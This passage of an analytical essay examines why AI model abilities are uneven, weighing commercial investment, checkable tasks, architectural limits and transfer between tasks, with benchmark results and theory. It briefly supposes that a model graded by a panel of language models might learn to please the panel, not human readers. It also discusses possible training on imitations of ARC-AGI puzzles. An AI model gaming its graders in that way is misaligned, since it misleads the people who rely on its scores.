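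Capabilities can also be uneven without any commercial cause. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible tasks spread along a line. A model has the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at distances *a* and *b* from the nearest such points on either side, its expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units long. The model is therefore good at some tasks and bad at others close by, even though nobody steered its training toward particular tasks.

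Users encounter the weak spots more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average gap is 5. But a task chosen at random falls in a long gap 80% of the time, so the average gap a user encounters is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer ones. Gans's model is theoretical and contains no data about real systems. It does provide a baseline for testing the commercial view, since an uneven profile supports that view only if the strengths line up with revenue better than they would by chance.

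### Checkable answers and repeatable practice

Two other explanations compete with commercial value. The first is verifiability, meaning whether someone can check an answer easily and reliably. In a November 2025 essay quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Karpathy called it the most predictive feature of what AI will learn to do. He used the term broadly, to mean that a model can start a new attempt, make a great many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward for the good ones.

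The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel) separates these conditions in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many copies of it in parallel, each from the same starting point. Karpathy's broad definition already covers repeated attempts, so the two disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. But the distinction between checking and repeating is useful because some work allows only one. A lawyer eventually learns whether a case succeeded, for example, but cannot argue it a thousand times before the same judge.

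Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs as a person would. Companies badly want this ability, and the results are easy to check, such as whether an order went through. Patel says progress has still been slow. Some of the reasons are technical. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He considers another reason underrated: Amazon will block a thousand agents that all try to buy something through its real website. Developers therefore have to train agents on copies of websites, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copies for sale are too buggy to be useful.

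This is awkward for a purely commercial account. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites by January 2026, and Kourabi and Patel report that computer use had long been high on Anthropic's list. Both companies plainly cared. They may still have spent too little, since 300 copies at $20,000 each cost only $6 million. Patel expects rapid improvement once models can write faithful copies themselves, which would make the obstacle temporary. His description may already be dated, because OpenAI claimed leading results in computer use for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, though a result can lead the field and still be modest. (Patel also treats the need for so much practice as itself a sign of a limit in how models learn.)

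Several kinds of work help to separate the three explanations:

| Kind of work | Can software check the result? | Can a model repeat it cheaply? | Commercial demand | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Largely, with tests | Yes | Large | Fast |
| Computer use | Yes | Only in copies | Large | Slow, by Patel's account |
| Prose | With difficulty | Yes | Large | Uneven, with complaints about GPT-5.2 |
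| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Small | Very fast |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Small | Better in GPT-4, by Karpathy's account, though GPT-4o lost to an Atari |

The entries for demand are rough judgements, and five cases are too few to settle much. Still, coding, computer use and prose all have large markets and have progressed very differently, so demand alone is a poor predictor. Mathematics and chess match in the first three columns and differ in the last. An ability that is easy to check and repeat can be trained, but companies still have to decide to train it, as they did with mathematics despite its small market.

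Verifiability may matter less in the future. Karpathy thinks developers can make almost anything checkable to some extent. He suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing. The grades would be only as good as the panel's assessment of prose, and a model might learn to write what scores well with the panel instead of what human readers like.

### Mathematics and freelance work

Mathematics has probably improved faster than any other subject, although few customers pay for competition solutions. Anthropic's October 2024 model scored 8% on a mock AIME, and the best score Epoch AI now lists for that test is 100%. Supporters of the commercial view can reply that mathematics was an investment. Companies may have hoped that practice in careful reasoning would make their models better at work that sells, or they may have wanted the prestige of a gold-medal score at the International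 Mathematical Olympiad.

Either motive is believable, but the simpler explanation is that mathematics was easy to train for, because a developer needs only problems with known answers, not a simulated website or office. Barber and Denain's interviewees also began to doubt the investment. One thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of training, and a founder said that training on mathematics does not carry over to other abilities as well as training on other tasks does. If companies are cutting back, the commercial view implies that progress in mathematics should slow relative to office work. The view could account for the training in mathematics by counting prestige as a kind of revenue, but then almost any training decision would count as commercial.

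Freelance work is the opposite case, since clients pay for it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to complete, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Wang and colleagues had only nine of the index's tasks to analyse, which suggests that its makers keep most of them private and that developers cannot easily train for them.

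Freelance work was just as valuable in 2025, when agents failed at nearly all of it, so its value alone cannot explain the improvement. A change in developers' effort might explain it, since the improvement coincides with the growth in enterprise workflows that Barber and Denain's interviewees described. A company that had just started buying such tasks in 2025 would show little benefit that year and much more a year later.

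In Anthropic's table, however, Claude Opus 5.5, another of the company's models, scores about 21%, roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic sells both Claude models for professional work, so different commercial priorities are unlikely to explain why one scores twice as high as the other. A difference in general strength seems more likely, though the newer model may also have been trained more on this kind of project.

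### When "they did not train for it" explains too much

Even at 41.3%, the best model falls short of the professional on most projects. A defender of the commercial view can always say that the developer has not trained it enough for those projects, and can say the same about chess, furniture manuals, laundry and anything else a model does badly. If a model unexpectedly does well, the defender can say that the developer must have trained it for the task. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely prove either claim wrong. Because this explanation would fit every possible result, it gives us no reason to expect one result over another.

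To avoid this, a defender has to measure effort separately from ability, before the scores come in. Public traces of effort include job advertisements, suppliers' orders and partnerships with software companies. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. A researcher could use such traces to rank domains by apparent investment, publish the ranking, and see whether the next generation of models improves most in the domains near the top.

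The ranking should also compare tasks that differ in commercial value but are otherwise similar. Coding and poetry differ both in revenue and in how easily a computer can grade them. A fairer comparison would use two office programs that are equally easy to copy and check, one with millions of users and the other with a few thousand. If commercial value itself matters, models should be better at using the popular program. The researcher would have to allow for the greater amount of online text about that program, perhaps by giving the models full manuals for both.

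Comparing developers is another way to test this view. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI's work in biology aims at early discovery, with models proposing changes to experiments and learning from the results. Anthropic has concentrated on later stages, including the documents that drug companies need for approval. If these investments shape what models do well, then among models of similar overall strength, OpenAI's should be better at designing experiments and Anthropic's at preparing approval documents. If both companies' models were equally good at both tasks, the difference in their investments would explain little.

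The assumption that effort works should also be falsifiable. If a developer spent heavily for several years on a domain with reliable graders and faithful simulations, and its models remained poor on new tasks from that domain, neglect would no longer be a credible explanation. Computer use looked like a possible example in Patel's account, but the simulations were often bad and the spending on them may have been small. Developers know which of their well-funded efforts have failed, but they have little reason to disclose them.

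## The view that failures show inherent limits

Under the commercial view, a developer could still spend heavily on a domain and fail. People who expect such failures say that language models have inherent limits. Some mean an architectural limit, which no training could remove. Others mean a learning limit, and it matters whether training never produces a solution or produces one only with far more examples than a person would need.

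A developer would respond differently in each case. An architectural limit calls for a new design, or a new way of using the old one. If training never finds the solution, more of the same training wastes money. If training needs a huge number of examples, the developer can buy them, but the model will stay weak in domains where nobody pays for them. The commercial view and the belief in limits can then both be right about the same model. The developer neglected a domain, and the neglect mattered because the model needs so many examples to learn.

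Critics often move from a claim about one trained model to a claim about its architecture. Marcus's complaint that language models lack a world model sounds like the second kind. But part of his evidence was a chatbot that broke a chess rule it could state correctly, which doesn't show that it would break the rule under every possible setting of its weights.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

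Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an architectural limit exists by working out what a network could do with the best possible weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) did this for transformers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, looking at problems that have to be solved step by step, such as following a ball in a shell game.

Suppose the ball is under the first of five cups. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap and ends at 2. A person can track the ball by remembering one number, its position, and updating it after each swap. Computer scientists call a procedure with a fixed number of possible memories a finite-state machine. This one has five, one for each position.

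A transformer that has to answer immediately has too few layers to apply 1,000 swaps one at a time, but it can work in parallel. Early layers could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, later layers could combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps, and twenty about a million. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would still need more rounds than the model can do.

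There is probably no cleverer method. Merrill and Sabharwal start from an earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems if it may grow wider as the input grows and its components can take majority votes. Sorting a list is in TC⁰, and so is multiplying two long numbers, which means that failures at multiplication need a different explanation. Tracking swaps among five cups is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which includes all of TC⁰. Nobody has proved that NC¹ is the larger class, but most complexity theorists believe it is. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. (With four cups or fewer, a shortcut exists.)

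The difficulty disappears if the transformer may write down the ball's position after each swap: 3, 5, 5, 2. To produce each number, it needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap on the list, and it can look up both in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine in this way. How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it may write before it answers:

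| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute | Five-cup problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Impossible for long lists, if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Nothing that needs more memory than about log *n* | Not known |
| About *n* | Any finite-state machine, and some harder problems | Solvable |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Solvable |

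Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which log *n* steps would help. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, who assumed that the network stores its numbers with limited precision. They also found that writing out steps lets a network with few layers solve problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

These theorems have limited bearing on deployed models. The impossibility result applies only when a model answers without writing anything first, and most leading models now write out their reasoning before answering. It did not prevent ChatGPT from writing down the whole board after each of its moves against the Atari. The result also concerns perfect accuracy on lists of unlimited length. A network with 100 layers may be able to combine a few hundred moves, and chess games rarely last longer.

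The encouraging results also have restrictions. To prove that a transformer can simulate a machine, Merrill and Sabharwal chose suitable weights and assumed an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design. Their proofs show that such weights exist, but training might never find them. They also warn that a polynomial number of steps could be far too many to run on a large network in practice. Under these theorems, a model that reasons in writing faces few architectural limits on ordinary step-by-step problems. When such a model loses track of a board, the cause is more likely to be poor training, poor input or a bad harness.

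### Where written reasoning helps least

Vision is more likely to have a persistent limit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They gave each original question to four people, who could use a pen and paper but no calculator or search engine, and kept it only if at least three solved it. Each surviving question has three variants with changed details, making 136 families of four. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions.

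An AI judge classified 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second judge gave almost the same figure. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Some concentration of visual errors is unsurprising because more than half of the questions include an image, but people did best on these questions. Across question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

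Extra reasoning made a large difference to mathematics and very little to vision. Kelly and colleagues' strictest score requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was tested at two settings:

| Gemini 4 Carbon | Average reasoning per question | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 29 tokens | 55.1% | 66.8% |
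| High effort | 6,616 tokens | 97.5% | 69.9% |

A plausible explanation is that written reasoning can only use what the network has already extracted from the picture. If the network mistakes two overlapping keys for one, more reasoning won't correct the count. About one failure in six involved objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

It is harder to say whether this is an inherent limit. Kelly and colleagues think that leading models usually have the ability to do these tasks but fail to use it consistently. All but one of their 12 best models solved every family at least once. That is a generous standard, since one right answer in 16 attempts at four different questions is enough, and a model can sometimes guess the answer when it is a small number. About half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its attempts.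 In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant while mostly getting the other three right, a pattern that chance lapses would not produce.

The speed of recent progress is stronger evidence against a fixed limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the strict vision measure, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. Outsiders don't know what the companies changed, but new versions of the same products would be unlikely to improve so fast if transformers could not process images well enough for these tasks.

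Models show similar weaknesses on other tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set 85 problems, such as counting separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Several stronger models have come out since. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) has 2,876 questions and reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues deliberately picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often models misread everyday pictures.

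### Intelligence as efficient learning

The claim that models learn inefficiently has a more formal version. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. What it already has consists of priors, meaning the knowledge built into it, and experience, meaning what it has practised. Chollet's full formula averages over a range of tasks and possible training histories. For a single task, in simplified form, it comes to:

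intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task differs from what the system has practised. If two players reach the same skill at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent on this definition. A test score alone doesn't show this difference. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this criticism of a 2024 contest based on Chollet's puzzles, in which some entrants had trained their programs on large numbers of artificial examples. Their scores showed skill at the puzzles, which is not what Chollet wanted to measure.

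How much practice a model needs matters to a buyer whose work keeps changing, though a company that only needs invoices processed may not care whether the model practised on a thousand or a billion. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) built on this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if models could soon learn on the job to use a browser or Excel, it would be pointless to buy training environments for such skills, and if they couldn't, AI able to do nearly all office work was not close. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use, so he saw the need to train each skill in advance as the limit itself.

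Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist useful. Her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, tomorrow she will have another small task just as specific, and nobody would build a separate training programme for each. He makes a similar point about robots. People learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he argues that the machines are good enough but lack a good way of learning.

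Patel accepts that a developer could train a model for any one of these tasks, but objects to the number of tasks and the price of each. This objection is compatible with the commercial view and helps explain why developers have to choose which tasks to train for.

Patel answered two objections. The first was that training a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. He agreed that this was true for common tools such as browsers, but thought that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company. The second was that developers only need to build an automated AI researcher, which could then discover a better way to learn. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. He added that a company expecting this would have no reason to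 teach its models to make slides.

That last inference is weak, because a company might expect its models to learn on the job in three years and still teach them to make slides now to have something to sell until then. A reader's comment below the essay raises a different objection. The commenter accepts that a model may need a thousand times more data than a person, but points out that a developer can run tens of thousands of copies and pool the data they collect, so the copies together could learn a job faster than a person does. The commenter admits that this would not work for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in a thousand places at once.

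Experts interviewed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shared some of Patel's concern. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists eight weaknesses, including poor learning on the job. Some of the experts thought AI could not automate most mental work unless models kept learning after their release. These were not habitual sceptics, as AISI had mostly chosen people who believed that scaling up language models would be enough.

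### Patel's change of mind

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he had accepted the idea of the automated researcher. Progress in mathematics did most to persuade him. In 2024 models could barely solve school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, because researchers can check a new training method against a measurable result.

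Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and do worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. But he now believes that a system with this defect could do enough AI research to remove it, so the limit would be real but short-lived.

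Others expect these limits to last longer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing all human experts before 2029 at about 20%, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil expects models to beat any video game sold on Steam by the end of 2027.

According to Patel, one of the key remaining differences between people and models is that people can quickly master an unfamiliar video game. Benchmark results had already cast doubt on this difference for small puzzle games.

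### The record on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that language models still did badly after five years of growing much larger. Models that reason before answering then made rapid progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.0% on a harder set from 2025.

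Models that answer immediately still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, so the sceptics were right about those models. Any who expected the weakness to remain once models could reason at length were wrong.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The scoring formula for each level divides the number of moves a typical successful person needs by the number the player needs, then squares the result. If the person needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model got stuck or that it succeeded but needed many more moves than a person.

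ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Scores for models rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
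|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures are also ARC Prize's, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In another post, Mowshowitz puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard harness.

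Part of the rise came from closing an elicitation gap. In July, OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game's history once it grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the old history with a summary, without adding any advice about the games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

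TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% although the models used different harnesses. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the standard one. But the harness can't explain all of the improvement, because the best OpenAI score on the standard harness alone rose from 0.20% in March to 70.3% in November.

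### Whether the scores reflect preparation

Training may explain much of the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for a puzzle benchmark without ever seeing the secret questions. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, has the model solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few puzzles in the test are really new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the organisation can't tell whether the training was deliberate.

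ARC Prize kept 110 of the third benchmark's 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones. It wants its official ranking to exclude, as far as possible, any system trained on large numbers of imitation games, but it can't inspect a company's training data. OpenAI says its changes to the harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this statement doesn't cover the games Astra may have been trained on. ARC Prize has not accused OpenAI of training on imitations. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it isn't claiming the model is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

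Even if the models had prepared for these games, their scores contradict the claim that they are inherently unable to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and plan a solution. If their design made this impossible, practice would not have helped. The scores also show that training can produce models that do this, at least for games of this kind.

The claim about efficiency is harder to judge. On OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. But the benchmark counts only moves made during the game, while Chollet's 2019 definition also counts everything the system practised beforehand. If Astra had already played a million invented puzzle games, it would look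 efficient on ARC-AGI-3 and very inefficient by Chollet's definition. In money terms, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Believers in inherent limits make their view untestable, as defenders of the commercial view do, if they attribute every success to secret preparation. They can avoid this by predicting how a model would score without the suspected practice. A developer could then test the prediction by leaving puzzle games out of one training run, keeping everything else the same, and running that model on ARC-AGI-3.

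## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Leaving puzzle games out of a training run would be a fair test only if we knew how much the rest of the training helps with such games. Researchers call it "transfer" when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If transfer is wide, a model trained heavily on code and mathematics will also get better at board games, so it hardly matters that its developer ignored them. If the model still played them badly, there would have to be another explanation, such as a limit in its design or its way of learning. If transfer is narrow, a domain the developer ignored will stay weak, as the commercial view predicts.

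Transfer between tasks is the first point on which the two views lead to different predictions. Dwarkesh Patel regards the need to train each skill separately as a limit in itself, so narrow transfer would not refute the view that failures reflect inherent limits.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Some of the correlation reflects when the models were released, since a model released years after another tends to do better on almost any task.

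Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind such correlations. The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is a weighted sum of each model's benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining spread while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

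For two benchmarks whose scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, the first principal component weights both equally and accounts for (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, of the total variance. For *p* such benchmarks that all correlate with one another at *r*, its share is (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p*, which approaches *r* as *p* grows.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half the variance, roughly what a large set of benchmarks would produce if they all correlated at 0.5. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar. The largest, 0.30, is for a set of graduate-level science questions, and the weights for programming, competition mathematics and games are nearly as large. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more regular than they are.

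Epoch AI then compared the size of each component with the size expected from random data of the same shape. After the first component, only the second came close to standing out from random data, and it was borderline. It has positive weights for simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore nicknamed it "Claudiness" and thinks it matches what Anthropic was trying to build.

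### The deep and contingent views

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. On the deep view, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. On the contingent view, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Scores still rise together because developers do all of that work to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

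Training an AI system on one task has sometimes improved its performance on others, but not always. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent view because Anthropic's models became very good at programming without also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that transfer between the two has limits. But the component behind this argument is barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI calls it only "a bit of evidence". Developers' spending on RL environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, although training in those environments could transfer widely.

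An invented example shows why correlated scores cannot decide the matter. Three developers each divide their budget equally between coding, law and chess:

| Developer | Spending on each skill | Coding score | Law score | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 million | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Medium | $20 million | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Large | $30 million | 70 | 65 | 60 |

Suppose the skills are separate, so each extra $10 million spent on one adds 20 points to its score and nothing to the others. The three columns still correlate perfectly, and the first component accounts for all the variance. A single shared ability that rises with a developer's total budget would produce the same table.

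The two explanations lead to different predictions when a developer changes its spending on only one skill. If the medium developer spent another $10 million on coding alone, its scores would be 70, 45 and 40 if the skills are separate. With one shared ability, and the same cost per point as before, all three scores would rise by about 7.

Another test would use a skill that no developer has worked on. If skills are separate, the large developer's model should do no better at it than the small developer's. Epoch AI proposes doing this by finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the first component. But because training data is secret, outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract the most attention, which would bias the choice.

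The answer also affects forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on nearly everything. On the contingent view, though, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress would continue only as long as they could fund it.

### Training on one field at a time

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained to reason in writing. They used reinforcement learning to train three versions of it, each on 40,000 problems from a different field: mathematics, programming, or subjects that depend on knowledge of the world. They kept all other settings the same, then tested each version on 16 benchmarks,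 including some in law, finance and medicine.

The version trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 across the other two fields, improving at programming but getting worse at knowledge questions. Training on programming also hurt performance on knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between fields that use similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may depend on interpreting a long document.

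The results for the third version, trained on knowledge questions, are harder to explain because it got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions require a broad mix of reasoning, including the kind needed for mathematics. That could explain why the model improved at mathematics, but not why it got worse at the questions it was trained on.

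They repeated the mathematics experiment with a different training algorithm and with a different model:

| Model and algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 |

Mathematics scores improved by about five points more than scores in the other fields each time. But the Llama model also improved by a small, statistically significant amount outside mathematics, so training in one field does not always harm the rest.

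Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing open models with the versions their makers had started from. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 elsewhere. But two models from a single family account for the entire average gain, and eight of the 18 got worse in their own fields. One of the two, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, gained 30.1 points in its own field and lost 23.3 outside it. The other, with 14 billion parameters, gained about 25 points both in its own field and outside it.

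Some of the losses may have little to do with reasoning. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test where the answer is usually "yes", "no" or "maybe". Guessing would score far higher than either, so the model probably failed to give its answers in a form the grader could read. The controlled experiment is better evidence than the survey of existing models.

### From simple games to mathematics

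Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, found much wider transfer. They trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The same network played both sides, and the only reward came from winning or losing, so its opponent improved as it did. The training included no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues then averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general academic knowledge:

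| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits that are also useful in mathematics. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling. Working this out means going through the cases one by one, much as a student might try *n* = 0, 1, 2 in an equation. A language model classified answers produced late in training and found this habit in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

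Part of the gain may instead have come from base models, which have had little or no post-training, learning from the games to work through a question and finish with an answer. That would help them use mathematics they already knew. The three models in the table that improved most were base models, while the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained least. The smallest model also improved when it copied 25,000 games by a stronger model instead of playing its own. Its average rose to 39.7, more than half the gain from self-play. But practice alone was not enough, because training against an opponent that moved at random did not help.

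An attempt to repeat the result only partly succeeded. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, ran the published SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score rose by about 18 points on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 50% to 45% on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on AMC-23. A fall of two problems could easily be chance, but the lack of the reported improvement is harder to explain that way.

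Feng and colleagues blame the reward, because a win reinforces whatever the model wrote during the game, whether that was a general method or a fact about the game, such as that a king beats a queen. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of games, and gave a win less weight if the reasoning was specific to the game. They also added a bonus for reasoning that developed from move to move. With these changes the model scored 60% on AMC-23 and solved six of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from three. Part of this improvement may have come from GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning rather than from playing the game.

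### From one office job to others

Developers now put much of their effort into office work, so they care more about transfer between jobs than about transfer from poker to algebra. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, to do customer support in a simulated company that sells computer parts online. The model had 23 software tools for looking up orders, checking whether parts fit together, processing returns and similar work. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and another language model checked the answers against them.

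After one training pass through 1,000 tasks in a simulation built by Surge AI, GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of 150 new tasks from the same simulation, up from 25.4%. This is a weak test of transfer. Surge AI explains that a model may learn peculiarities of the simulation, such as its tools or its grader, that help just as much on the new tasks.

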